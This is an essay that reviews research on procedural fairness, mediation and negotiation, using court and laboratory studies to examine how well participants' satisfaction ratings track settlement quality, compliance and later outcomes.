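In the 1970s Folger and his colleagues found that people who are given a voice and still get a poor outcome can react worse than people who are given no voice. They called this the frustration effect. It can occur when a peer agrees that the outcome is unfair. In *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) later reviewed conflicting results of this kind, which had led some researchers to question the role of voice.

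A mediation survey could easily miss the frustration effect, because most parties fill in the form before they have described the settlement to a friend or a different lawyer. If somebody tells them a week later that they should have held out for twice as much, the program's records will still list them as satisfied.

Management researchers use the term pseudo-voice for inviting employees' opinions with no intention of considering them. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel surveyed 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare institution. Opportunities to speak did less to encourage employees to speak up if they thought their manager disregarded what they said. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. The survey was done only once, so the conflict may have come first and discouraged people from speaking.

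The managers rated their own disregard for employees' input at 2.50 on a seven-point scale, while the employees rated it at 2.08. De Vries concludes that employees "were more frequently deceived than they thought". This is a strong conclusion to draw from 14 managers and a gap of less than half a point, especially as both averages are near the bottom of the scale. But managers are unlikely to exaggerate a fault of this kind, and employees can hardly know about every suggestion a manager ignored.

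People can also be too suspicious of a procedure. *When do fair procedures not matter?* (Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues, 2009) describes an "identity violation effect". In two studies, with 108 and 277 participants, voice did not raise ratings of either the procedure or the outcome when the outcome violated something central to a person's sense of self. These participants tended to look for a flaw in the procedure and concluded that nobody had considered their opinions. A mediator who listened well might therefore be rated a poor listener if their proposal conflicts with a party's religious beliefs.

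Culture affects how much people mind having no say in decisions. In *Culture and Procedural Justice*, Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) asked 136 business students in the United States and 118 trade students in China to imagine a new manager. Some read about a manager who consulted the staff repeatedly before deciding, and others about one who announced decisions without consulting them. The lack of consultation reduced commitment to the imaginary company more among the Americans, who scored lower on power distance, the extent to which people see inequality between those in authority and everyone else as natural or even desirable. Further studies that included Germany, Mexico and Hong Kong found the same pattern, as did one that compared individuals within a single culture.

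The evidence for power distance as the cause is weaker in the student comparison. Answers to the four questions that measured it were barely consistent with one another within either country. Their reliability was .26, and researchers usually want at least .70. Lind, Tyler and Huo had also found that perceived voice and perceived fairness were equally closely related in cultures with low and high power distance. People in both kinds of culture may think a hearing is fair and differ mainly in how much they resent not getting one. Either way, a company that compared its mediators' satisfaction scores across countries would partly be measuring attitudes to authority.

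### Which signs people notice

The timing of the decision is the most useful clue, at least if people know about it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students rated the procedure 0.55 points lower when they commented after the decision than when they commented before it. But they still preferred commenting too late to not commenting, and in other settings timing may not matter. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* describes two laboratory experiments in which a late chance to speak led to more negative emotions and a greater wish to withdraw than an early one, but only when the leader seemed confident. Perhaps people expect less from a leader who seems unsure and are content just to be heard.

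Information from other people also helps, such as someone else's comparable outcome or a peer's opinion that the result was unfair. Repeated dealings should help too, since an employee whose last five suggestions had no effect has some basis for predicting whether the sixth will.

A listener's manner is a poor guide to whether they will act on what people say. Taking notes and rephrasing helped Korsgaard's leaders most when they decided against their teams, and the contestants with the cardboard box could not have known that nobody would grade their work. Having a chance to speak can also distract people from faults they would otherwise hold against an authority. In an experiment in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2006), participants reacted worst to an experimenter who had openly favored someone else, but only if they had no chance to speak themselves.

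Telling people plainly how a procedure works doesn't always change how fair they think it is, either. In another experiment, Brockner and colleagues gave some students a sheet saying that their test score depended partly on their dress and demeanor and on only two of the ten tasks they had completed. These students rated the fairness of the methods 4.29 out of 7, while students who read that the scoring was objective and covered all ten tasks rated it 4.24. Similar sheets had worked in two earlier studies, so the result may be a fluke. But a mediation program probably shouldn't assume that a line of small print about how its mediator works will change anyone's opinion of it.

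A good result can also hide a bad process from a survey that covers only the winners. In a simulated trial by Lind and Lissak, some participants learned that the judge was friendly with the opposing lawyer. The verdict had a much larger effect on their satisfaction with the procedure than it had on that of the other participants. Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that the winners were especially pleased because they had won in spite of the friendship.

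Parties to a one-day mediation have to judge it mostly by the mediator's manner. They may never learn when the mediator settled on a proposal, especially if they spend the day in separate rooms. They also can't rerun the session with different priorities, although someone testing an AI mediator could.

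## Court and mediation studies that compare ratings with awards and later compliance

Litigants can lose thousands of dollars, whereas many people in the laboratory experiments had only a few dollars or an imaginary job at stake. Court files also show what litigants asked for, what they got and whether anyone had to return to court to enforce it. Researchers who match those files to surveys can check whether the people who liked the process also did well. But researchers can seldom set the outcome in advance, so it is harder to tell what caused a high rating.

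### Hearings instead of settlements

In 1985, New Jersey's courts began an arbitration program for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce a backlog of trials. In *Alternative Adjudication*, MacCoun, Hensler and colleagues (1988) examined more than 1,000 cases filed in 1983 or 1985 and found no significant change in the share that went to trial, which was already small. According to MacCoun, the arbitration hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92 percent of cases to 45 percent, and cases took longer to finish.

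The evaluation also surveyed about 300 litigants. Both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. MacCoun concludes that they were "voting with their feet" for a hearing. That may be a little strong, because arbitration was mandatory for eligible cases, and some litigants may have had a hearing only because their lawyers hadn't settled in time. An arbitrator's award also gives both sides an inexpensive estimate of what the case is worth, which is another reason to want a hearing. But litigants could still have settled privately, as almost everyone had done two years earlier. New Jersey Courts' *Automobile Arbitration Program Report to the Governor and Legislature* (2009) credits the program with helping to resolve nearly 600,000 cases by its twenty-fourth year.

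People who look back on a finished case also tend to rate hearings above settlements. In *The Perception of Justice*, Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1989) studied both sides of personal-injury cases in three state courts. Litigants viewed trials and arbitration hearings more favorably than settlement conferences, in which a judge encourages the two sides to make a deal. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a later article on the same kinds of cases, added settlements the two sides reached without a judge. Litigants thought trials and arbitration were fairer than these settlements too, apparently because they believed their case was treated with more respect at a hearing.

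Litigants thought trial was fairer than settlement, even though they can refuse a settlement but have to live with a verdict. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people mainly want control over the result. MacCoun adds that people who lose at trial also tend to view the process surprisingly favorably. Mediation ends in a settlement but lets the parties speak, so its ratings probably depend on how much the mediator has them talk rather than their lawyers.

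### Accepting an arbitrator's award

Court arbitration offers a better test of whether litigants think a hearing was fair than interviews do, because litigants have to decide whether to accept the award. In an interview, they may call the hearing fair only to seem gracious. In most court arbitration programs, a neutral attorney hears the case under relaxed rules of evidence, and the award becomes the court's judgment unless someone asks for a new trial (Wissler and Dauber, *Court-Connected Arbitration*, 2007).

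In the New Jersey program, litigants who thought the hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award. Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and Park tested this again in 1993 with litigants from federal courts in nine states. MacCoun reports that they found procedural justice predicted acceptance with a path coefficient of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the size of the award. A path coefficient estimates how many standard deviations one variable changes when another rises by one standard deviation and the rest of the model stays the same. By that measure, perceived fairness was more than twice as strongly linked to acceptance as the size of the award was.

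This is some of the best evidence that process ratings are informative, because the ratings were associated with a decision that could cost the litigant thousands of dollars. But the figures may understate how much the size of the award mattered. If litigants rate the procedure after they know the award, a good award can raise the fairness rating, and the 0.47 then includes some of the award's influence. Litigants also accept an award simply by letting a deadline pass, so people who can't afford a trial count as accepting it whatever they think of it.

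The size of an award doesn't measure its quality, either, because $5,000 is generous for a sprained wrist and far too little for a broken back. The 0.20 figure therefore applies only to outcome favorability.

### Money and satisfaction in Albuquerque

Ratings and monetary outcomes differed most strikingly in a small-claims court in Albuquerque, New Mexico. LaFree and Rack's *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* compared 306 cases that a judge decided with 153 that ended in a mediated money settlement. The cases were from 1990 and 1991, and claimants sought up to $5,000. Volunteers mediated in pairs, in sessions with a median length of 70 minutes. They were trained to concentrate on the process and avoid giving opinions on settlements.

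LaFree and Rack divided what each claimant obtained by what that claimant had asked for, so someone who sued for $1,000 and got $600 scored 0.60. The average was 0.65 before a judge and 0.61 in mediation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages for particular groups of claimants differed much more. "Anglo" is the usual word in the region for non-Hispanic white people, and 88 percent of the minority claimants were Hispanic.

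| Claimants | Judge's decision | Mediated settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Anglo women | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Minority men | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Minority women | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The gap comes partly from the kinds of cases people brought. Anglo men were more likely to be collecting unpaid debts for a business or to have a lawyer, and debt collectors tend to get most of what they ask for. Minority claimants more often sued as individuals over a private dispute. After LaFree and Rack adjusted for such differences, there was no statistically significant ethnic or gender gap in the judges' decisions.

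In mediation, the same adjustment cut the gap between minority men and Anglo men from 0.38 to 0.20, or about $200 on a $1,000 claim, which was still statistically significant. For minority women, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.15 and was no longer significant. Case differences therefore explain about half of the disparity. The rest could be due to the mediation itself or to something the researchers didn't measure, such as the strength of the evidence.

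The mediators' ethnicity seems to have mattered. When both mediators were Anglo, Anglo claimants averaged 0.72 and minority claimants 0.37. When both belonged to minorities, the averages were 0.61 and 0.50, and the difference was not significant. That comparison includes only 16 minority claimants, too few to conclude that the disparity had disappeared.

In the same project, Hermann, LaFree and colleagues (1993, *MetroCourt Project Final Report*) found that minority claimants were more likely than other claimants to be satisfied with the mediation process. Minority women were the most satisfied group and white women the least, although white women who were sued paid less in mediation than in court. A program manager who saw only the questionnaires might have concluded that mediation was working especially well for minority women.

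### Why claimants who got less could be more satisfied

One explanation is that many minority claimants wanted something other than money. They reached non-monetary settlements, such as a repair or the return of property, in 26 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for Anglo claimants. They were also more satisfied with these settlements than with purely monetary ones. LaFree and Rack left such cases out of the money comparison because they could not reliably price the settlements, so the ratios omit some of the outcomes that minority claimants liked best.

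But LaFree and Rack also found signs of unequal treatment. Respondents conceded less to minority claimants, and Anglo mediators tended to treat money claims by Anglos as firm and those by minorities as open to negotiation. Minority claimants dropped their claims entirely in 16.7 percent of cases, compared with 5.7 percent for other claimants. In one such case, a woman was suing for repairs to a trailer she had bought and for its title. The seller began by saying, "I won't pay any money", and she gave up the whole claim and got nothing in return.

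A case about a silver belt buckle shows how hard it can be to interpret a satisfaction rating. A Hispanic woman who owned a jewelry business wanted an Anglo businessman to pay the cost of a buckle he had damaged, and they reached a non-monetary settlement. She reported that she was "very satisfied" with the outcome, but she also told the researchers that she wasn't happy with it and hadn't felt comfortable confronting him. Anyone who saw only the form would have had no reason to question her rating. Perhaps avoiding a confrontation mattered more to her than the buckle, or perhaps she was being polite.

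In ten of the cases LaFree and Rack studied, a minority woman appeared before two female mediators. Nine of these cases ended in agreement during the session and the tenth immediately afterwards. LaFree and Rack could analyze six of them in money terms, and in those six the women received an average of 6 percent of what they had claimed. Six cases are too few to support a general conclusion about female mediators, but they show that a high settlement rate can accompany very poor results.

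Accepting a low ratio can also be sensible. Mediated agreements in Albuquerque didn't automatically become court orders, and some debt-collection lawyers accepted less in exchange for a better chance of being paid. One let debtors tell her how much they could afford, explaining, "I find you get more that way." She had enough experience to know what she was giving up, but the woman with the trailer probably didn't.

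Howe and Fiala (2008), in *Process Matters*, later surveyed parties to small-claims mediation in New Mexico and found that satisfaction was related to parts of the process that depend on the mediator's behavior and skills. Training mediators in those skills could presumably raise a program's satisfaction scores. It might not have improved monetary outcomes in Albuquerque, though, because the group with poor outcomes was already giving the highest ratings.

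### What makes an agreement last

Later compliance is a better test of an agreement than what people think of it on the day. McEwen and Maiman, in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, found that defendants in Maine were nearly twice as likely to comply fully with a mediated outcome as with a judge's order. They attribute some of the difference to features more common in settlements than in judgments, and the rest to consent, because people feel pressure to do what they have agreed to do.

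Parties who settle in mediation may also be more willing to pay from the start. LaFree and Rack found that respondents in mediated cases had admitted owing a larger share of the claim than respondents in cases that went before a judge. Mediation's advantage in compliance also varies from place to place. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, cites one earlier study in which compliance was only marginally better after mediation than after a judgment, and others in which between 59 and 93 percent of parties complied with mediated agreements.

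None of this shows whether satisfied parties comply more than dissatisfied ones who used the same procedure. MacCoun mentions a 2003 study by Long in which perceptions of the procedure affected compliance with mediated outcomes. If that holds generally, fairness ratings given on the day of the mediation would be somewhat useful for predicting whether the agreement will last.

The quality of an agreement may be less useful for predicting long-term success than one would expect. In *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, Pruitt and colleagues (1993) recorded 73 community mediation sessions and interviewed the participants immediately afterwards and again four to eight months later. The researchers rated each agreement by how far it solved the immediate problems. These ratings were unrelated to long-term success, including whether the parties complied.

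With 73 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be distinguishable from zero, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. But the result makes sense for neighbors, who can sign a thorough agreement about a fence and later fight about a dog. Solving the immediate problem is also a narrow standard, because an agreement could meet it and still leave both sides worse off than another deal would have.

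Mediators who show empathy seem to get better results in the short run. In *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation*, Zubek, Pruitt and colleagues (1992) observed hearings at two community centers in New York State. They measured success by whether the parties reached agreement, whether they achieved their goals, and how satisfied they were immediately afterwards. Mediators were more successful when they showed empathy, structured the discussion and stimulated the parties' thinking. Success was also more likely when the parties worked on the problem together, and less likely when they were hostile.

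The psychologist Robert Emery and his colleagues randomly assigned separating parents to mediate or litigate their custody disputes and followed up with them 12 years later. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports that, among parents who didn't live with their children, those who had mediated kept in closer contact with the children and had more influence over how the other parent raised them. This greater involvement didn't lead to more conflict between the parents.

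Because of the random assignment, these differences can't simply reflect a tendency for cooperative parents to choose mediation. The study also covers effects on the children, who took no part in the bargaining, although more contact with a parent isn't good for every child. But because it compares whole procedures, it can't show whether any benefit of mediation came from parents feeling heard, making a better plan or avoiding a court fight.

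Few studies include any follow-up. The Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, which pools the results of earlier research, found 15 studies of satisfaction with the outcome but only one of long-term satisfaction. Five studies covered compliance, which they measured by whether people thought the agreement had been kept.

### What mediators did in Maryland

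Maryland's courts funded a more detailed study of what happens after mediation. Charkoudian and colleagues studied small civil cases in which volunteers offered free help on the day of the trial. About 88 percent of the volunteers said they were mediating, and the others held settlement conferences. The comparison group came from the same courts on days when no volunteer was present, so no one in it had turned mediation down.

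An average of 4.3 months later, people who had tried mediation reported a better relationship with the other side than people who had gone to trial without it. They were also more likely to think that the outcome was working. These results include people who had not reached a settlement in mediation.

After 12 months, the researchers checked the court records. In 69 of 183 cases, a party had returned to court for an enforcement action, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include appeals. The odds of such an action were about 62 percent lower in cases settled in mediation than in the other cases, after adjustment for case type and other factors. Settlements that parties negotiated on their own, typically in the hallway before trial, showed no clear benefit, but there were only 15 of these, too few to establish that mediated settlements last longer than unmediated ones.

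The Administrative Office of the Courts' companion study, *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), examined which mediator behaviors make a difference. Trained observers sat in on sessions and classified what the mediators said. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the session, telephoned them some months later and checked court records after a year. They grouped the mediators' behavior into four kinds and adjusted for factors such as participants' initial attitudes and whether anyone had previously called the police.

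| The more the mediator spent time on ... | Right after the session | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting emotions and interests | Participants believed more in talking and in the court's concern | No detectable difference |
| Asking participants for solutions | More mutual understanding, less sense of pressure, more agreements | Fewer returns to court |
| Offering opinions and solutions | No detectable difference | Less satisfaction with the outcome |
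| Meeting each side separately | More sense of pressure, less satisfaction | More returns to court |

Reflecting, in which the mediator repeats back the feelings and concerns a participant expresses, is the closest of these techniques to performed listening. It made people feel better on the day, but there was no sign of any effect a few months later. This is what one would expect if paraphrase and sympathy improve people's mood but not the agreement.

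However, reflecting didn't raise ratings of whether the mediator had listened, understood and shown respect. The estimated effect was slightly negative and could easily have been zero. So the study only partly supports the worry about performed listening, since participants didn't rate mediators as better listeners merely for paraphrasing. The observers counted how often mediators reflected a feeling but didn't judge whether the reflections were accurate. If accurate reflections raise ratings and clumsy ones lower them, the two effects could have canceled out.

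Asking the parties for solutions had the widest benefits. The mediator asked what they would suggest, summarized their ideas and checked how each might work for them, so the proposals came from the parties. A one-unit increase on the study's scale for this behavior was associated with about 65 percent lower odds of returning to court.

### Where the day's ratings gave the right signal

Participants' immediate reactions to separate meetings were consistent with what happened later. When the mediator kept the two sides apart for longer, participants felt more pressure and were less satisfied, and their cases were more likely to return to court. The odds of a return were about 80 percent higher when the mediator spent 30 percent of the session in separate meetings instead of 20 percent. Hostility could also explain this pattern, because mediators often separate people who are very hostile, but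 the researchers tried to control for it.

When mediators gave opinions and pushed their own solutions, it had no detectable effect on how participants felt right after the session, so a survey that day would not have revealed a problem. Months later, however, those participants were less satisfied with the outcome and less inclined to recommend the process.

Participants whose mediator had handled more cases in the previous year were less likely to say in the survey that they and the other side had understood each other, but their cases were also less likely to return to court. The odds of a return fell by about 18 percent for every ten additional cases the mediator had handled. A court that chose mediators by that survey question would therefore have favored less experienced ones, whose cases returned more often. The link between experience and returns to court was only just statistically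 significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

This study ran 72 tests, comparing four kinds of mediator behavior with 18 outcomes. At the usual threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if mediators' behavior made no difference, and the study found 15. Most of these findings are therefore probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance.

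The more serious gap is that the analysis of returns to court doesn't include the ratings people gave after the session. The researchers had collected both, so they could have tested whether participants who felt heard were less likely to return to court later. Without that test, readers can only compare the behaviors linked to good ratings with those linked to durable outcomes, and these overlapped only partly.

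### Who mediates and who replies

Most mediation programs can't assign people at random as Emery did, and those who agree to mediate differ from those who refuse. In Albuquerque, claimants with lawyers were more likely to refuse, and Anglo women were more likely than others to accept. If people who like compromise choose mediation, they may rate it highly and keep their agreements even if the mediator contributed little to either result.

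Self-selection may bias ratings less than expected. Roselle Wissler's *The Effects of Mandatory Mediation* compared voluntary and compulsory programs in two kinds of court and found few differences in case outcomes or participants' evaluations. But people ordered to mediate can still decide whether to settle, so comparing those who settled with those who didn't involves self-selection in both kinds of program.

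People also choose whether to answer the survey. In San Mateo, California, Conomy and Flagg (2000) found that 91 percent of respondents considered mediation a positive experience, but only 208 of the 600 people who received the questionnaire returned it. Assuming all 208 answered that question, the true figure could range from 32 percent, if everyone who failed to reply had a bad experience, to 97 percent, if they all had a good one. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the survey where in that range the true figure lies.

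Unhappy participants seem to be harder to reach for follow-up. The Maryland researchers tried to contact each person up to five times and offered $10, but reached only 114 of the 269 people in the study of mediators' behavior. The people they reached had rated the mediator higher for listening and understanding than those they didn't reach. The follow-up therefore probably makes the later results look better than they were, and it provides less information about participants who felt ignored. But people whose faith in talking to the other side had grown most during the session were also harder to reach.

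The Albuquerque interviews had much higher response rates, with replies from 88 percent of the parties in mediated cases and 79 percent in cases before a judge. But in the judged cases, 87 percent of claimants replied and only 71 percent of defendants.

Court records avoid this problem because they don't depend on people answering the telephone. But they show a broken agreement only if somebody complains. A tenant whose landlord never pays the promised $200 may decide that another morning in court isn't worth it, and the file will then look the same as that of a tenant who was paid.

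### What counts as a good settlement

Researchers disagree on how to score even monetary settlements. LaFree and Rack's main analysis divides the amount the claimant receives by the amount claimed. An alternative, which they attribute to Neil Vidmar, first subtracts whatever the respondent admits owing from both amounts, on the grounds that the parties are disputing only the remainder. If a claimant asks for $1,000, the respondent admits owing $400 and they settle on $700, the first ratio is 0.70 and Vidmar's is (700 − 400) / (1,000 − 400), or 0.50.

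The choice of measure affects the conclusions. Claimants in Albuquerque did about as well in mediation as before a judge by the simple ratio, but significantly worse by Vidmar's measure, averaging 0.52 in mediation and 0.61 before a judge. Vidmar's measure also made the adjusted gap for minority women significant. LaFree and Rack traced that change to only two cases, in which the claimants were professional debt collectors.

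Both ratios also depend on how much the claimant demanded. Someone who demands $5,000 for a $500 repair and receives $500 has a simple ratio of 0.10, even though the settlement covers the repair, while someone with a $2,000 claim who asks for only $500 and receives it has a ratio of 1.00. To find out which settlements matched the legal merits, a researcher would need experts to estimate each claim's value from the case file without knowing the outcome. Neither the Albuquerque ratios nor the Maryland surveys include such an estimate. Edwards (2013), writing about where mediation belongs in trial courts, notes that scholars repeatedly complain about a lack of reliable data.

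## Negotiation experiments that score the deal as well as the feelings about it

Court files don't show how much each side cared about each issue in dispute. The woman with the damaged belt buckle may have wanted money, an apology or an end to the argument, and nobody could score her settlement without knowing which. In a simulated negotiation, researchers usually set the priorities themselves by telling each participant how many points every possible term is worth. They can then work out how well each person did and whether the pair missed a deal that both would have preferred.

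### Counting missed gains

A negotiator's score is usually the sum of their points for each issue. In an experiment by Urmi and Baten (2026), *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, a job candidate and an HR representative bargained over salary, bonus, stock options and vacation days. Each issue had five possible settlements, giving 5⁴ = 625 possible packages. The researchers scored all 625 in advance to ensure that some were good for both sides without being obvious. These scores make it possible to count how many of the other 624 packages both people would have preferred to the one they agreed on.

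Assigned points differ from real preferences, since a student may not care much about imaginary vacation days. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of simulated disputes between people from different cultures, comes closer to real preferences by scoring agreements according to the disputants' own stated priorities. A mediator could do the same with real parties if they were willing to state their priorities honestly.

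Some missed gains are trades, such as giving up the apology to get the refund. Others arise when both sides want the same thing and don't realize it. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both like delivery in June, but each assumes the other wants September. They settle on July, and each thinks the other has made a concession. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators overlooked completely compatible interests and settled for worse agreements as a result. This error seemed unrelated to the more familiar one of assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A negotiator who is good at finding trades may therefore still miss a shared interest.

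Psychologists call an agreement "lose-lose" if both sides would have been better off under another available agreement. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that such agreements are pervasive. They also say these agreements leave both parties less satisfied and less prosperous. If so, low ratings might help a mediation program find its worst settlements. But a pair like the buyer and seller who settled on July wouldn't know they had missed a better deal.

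People sometimes agree when they should walk away. If a seller needs at least $500 and a buyer can't justify paying more than $400, any price leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal. *The agreement bias in negotiation* (Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson, 2010) found that in negotiations like this, giving a negotiator just one teammate made an impasse more likely. This seems to be partly because people negotiating alone want to be liked. They came across as more agreeable than teams did, and agreeable behavior made a deal more likely. So the parties' consent doesn't guarantee that a settlement is better than none, and a likable mediator might give them one more person they don't want to disappoint.

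### How much feelings reveal about points

The 104 students who negotiated over recycling equipment could make both kinds of mistake. Their exercise included issues they could trade, issues on which they wanted the same thing, and issues on which one side's gain was the other's loss. Along with the Subjective Value Inventory, they answered single questions about how satisfied they were with the outcome and whether it was better or worse than they had expected. The correlations Curhan and colleagues report vary widely.

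| Part of the inventory | Points won | Better than expected | Satisfied with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the terms | .25 | .76 | .83 |
| Feelings about the self | −.06 | .46 | .53 |
| Feelings about the process | .16 | .70 | .71 |
| Feelings about the relationship | .05 | .56 | .61 |
| Whole inventory | .12 | .73 | .81 |

The points students won account for 1 to 2 percent of the variation in their overall inventory scores, while whether the result beat their expectations accounts for about 53 percent. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because students answered the question about expectations on the same occasion as the inventory, and a good mood would have raised both. But even their feelings about the terms were far more closely related to expectations than to points.

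Students who were satisfied with the outcome also tended to feel good about the process, with a correlation of .71. So even when a form asks about the outcome separately, as the Nebraska form does, the answers may still reflect how people felt about the process.

The sample was too small to measure weak relationships precisely. For example, the correlation of .16 between points and feelings about the process could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about .34. The points also measured each student's individual result, which a student can improve at the other side's expense, so the table doesn't directly show whether pairs with higher joint gains felt better.

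Urmi and Baten's experiment partly addresses this, because it accounted for both individual and joint points. Fifty pairs negotiated by chat for six rounds. After the third round, one member of each pair privately learned of a better alternative outside the negotiation. From then on, people spent more time pressing their own demands. Those who shifted most toward this gave lower scores on the inventory, especially for rapport, even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of points. These changes in behavior explained roughly another 20 percent of the variation in how people felt, but didn't reliably predict the points.

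The ratings in this experiment gave useful information about how the negotiation had gone but little about the value of the deal. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who already disliked their counterpart may have bargained harder because of it.

### Better deals that feel worse

Expectations can also make negotiators less satisfied with better deals. A negotiator usually has a target, the price they hope for, and a lower bound, the worst price they would accept. Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002), in *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, compared people who focused on one or the other. Those who focused on their targets got objectively better deals but were less satisfied with them.

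Suppose two people are each selling a car. Both hope for $10,000 and would accept as little as $6,000. One focuses on the $10,000, holds out for $8,500, and feels $1,500 short. The other focuses on the $6,000, takes $7,500, and feels $1,500 ahead. The second seller would rate their adviser higher in a satisfaction survey, despite getting $1,000 less for the car.

In the last experiment, the researchers reminded some negotiators of their lower bound after the negotiation. A working-paper version, *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations* (2002), specifies that the reminder came just before the satisfaction questions. The reminder made people who had focused on their targets more satisfied, although it came too late to improve their deals.

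A mediator could probably raise satisfaction scores just by asking "What was the least you would have accepted?" at the end of the day. This needn't be dishonest. The negotiators in the experiment had done well, and the reminder brought their satisfaction closer to their results. But the same question would presumably also comfort someone who had settled for barely more than their minimum. Anyone comparing two mediators' scores would need to know which of them had asked it.

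Galinsky, Seiden and colleagues (2002), in *The Dissatisfaction of Having Your First Offer Accepted*, found that negotiators whose first offer was accepted immediately were more likely to think about how they could have done better, and were less satisfied as a result. For example, a landlord who asks for $5,000 and gets immediate agreement might wonder whether the tenant would have paid $7,000.

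An efficient mediator could leave the parties less satisfied. If the mediator proposes after ten minutes that the buyer get the refund and drop the demand for an apology, both parties may suspect that they gave in too early, whereas the same terms might feel like an achievement after five hours of haggling. A mediator trained to maximize satisfaction could learn to hold back a good proposal until the parties were tired enough to appreciate it. This is an extrapolation, because the people in the experiments bargained directly, without a mediator, but it would be easy to test by comparing ratings of identical agreements that took different amounts of time to reach.

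Satisfaction also depends on whom people compare themselves with. Novemsky and Schweitzer's *What Makes Negotiators Happy* reports that people are more satisfied when they learn that they did better than someone outside their negotiation, but less satisfied when they learn that they did better than their counterpart. A mediator who keeps the parties in separate rooms has a lot of control over which of these comparisons each party hears.

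### Being considerate at the expense of the deal

Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008), in *Relational accommodation in negotiation*, describe a theory that two negotiators who both care a great deal about their relationship tend to reach inefficient agreements while building trust and goodwill. Something similar happens in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a poor husband and wife each sell their most treasured possession to buy the other a present, and each sale makes the other's present useless.

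To test the theory, Curhan, Neale and colleagues had pairs of strangers negotiate employment terms within an imaginary company. Some pairs read that the company was egalitarian and others that it was hierarchical. As the researchers had predicted, pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient deals but had higher relational capital, their term for trust and goodwill between negotiators. Because the researchers decided which description each pair read, the difference probably isn't due to friendlier people choosing friendlier companies.

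One likely reason is that considerate people are reluctant to say what they want. A buyer who thinks it would be rude to insist on the money may accept half the refund and half an apology. If the seller is too polite to mention how much the apology would hurt, neither of them learns enough to suggest a full refund with no apology.

This is the strongest evidence here that what raises rapport can also lower joint gains. A mediator might have the same effect by encouraging both sides to be accommodating, but would be less likely to do so by asking both sides about their priorities.

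But good feelings don't have to come with a worse deal. Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026), in *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical*, analyzed five studies with 2,401 participants. In one, 231 MBA students each negotiated up to ten times with randomly assigned partners and rated each partner on seven-point scales. They rated women about 0.2 points higher than men for both listening and fairness. The partner's gender made no detectable difference to the economic results or to whether the deal made use of shared interests.

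Townsend and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,030 anonymous online negotiations over camping supplies, in which points were worth real money. Participants liked female partners slightly more, although points did not differ and outside readers couldn't guess anyone's gender from the transcripts. In the 2008 experiment, pairs of women had reached lower joint outcomes than pairs of men, but in these negotiations neither negotiator's gender was significantly related to joint points.

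The transcripts suggest that the better impressions came partly from accepting offers. Women did this more often, and it explained part of the difference in liking even after the researchers controlled for points. They also cite earlier work in which concessions made the other side feel more fairly treated and better heard. So a high rating for listening may partly be a response to getting one's way. A mediator has no money of their own to concede, though. The nearest equivalent would be persuading one party to give way, which might please the other at that party's expense.

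### Whether good feelings pay off later

Job offers are a good place to look for lasting effects because the two sides must keep dealing with each other. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed people about their job offer negotiations and again one year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their jobs and pay, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these, including satisfaction with pay.

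This result suggests that good feelings about a negotiation are more than consolation for a poor deal. The evidence would be stronger if it included a measure other than people's own attitudes, since a cheerful person may give high ratings both times. A well-run company might also negotiate pleasantly and then be pleasant to work for, in which case the feelings reflected what the employer was like but didn't cause the later satisfaction. Even so, the new employee could learn something from those feelings that the salary didn't show.

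Good feelings can also lead to better deals. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate in two rounds. Participants who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even when the researchers controlled for the first round's economic results. They were also keener to negotiate with the same person again, but having won more points did not have this effect. The increase in joint gains matters most because it means that the participants who felt better weren't simply taking advantage of partners who trusted them. People who trust each other are probably more willing to reveal their priorities, which makes trades easier to find.

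The benefit seems to depend on staying with the same counterpart. Becker and Curhan (2018), in *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*, studied people who moved from one counterpart to another. According to MIT Sloan's *Why Trump’s pride in his negotiating ability may be backfiring* (2017), one group was transportation company employees bargaining with a series of fuel suppliers, and the other was business students who played four simulated negotiations in a row. In both groups, people who felt better after one deal did worse in the next.

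The researchers blame pride, which can make people overconfident and careless. Among the students, pride explained the effect for men but not for women. MIT News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction* reports that the pattern disappeared among the fuel buyers if they went home overnight. Luck evening out could explain some of the rebound after a bad deal, but it wouldn't depend on whether the buyers had gone home between deals. A party who leaves one mediation feeling triumphant probably shouldn't start another the same day.

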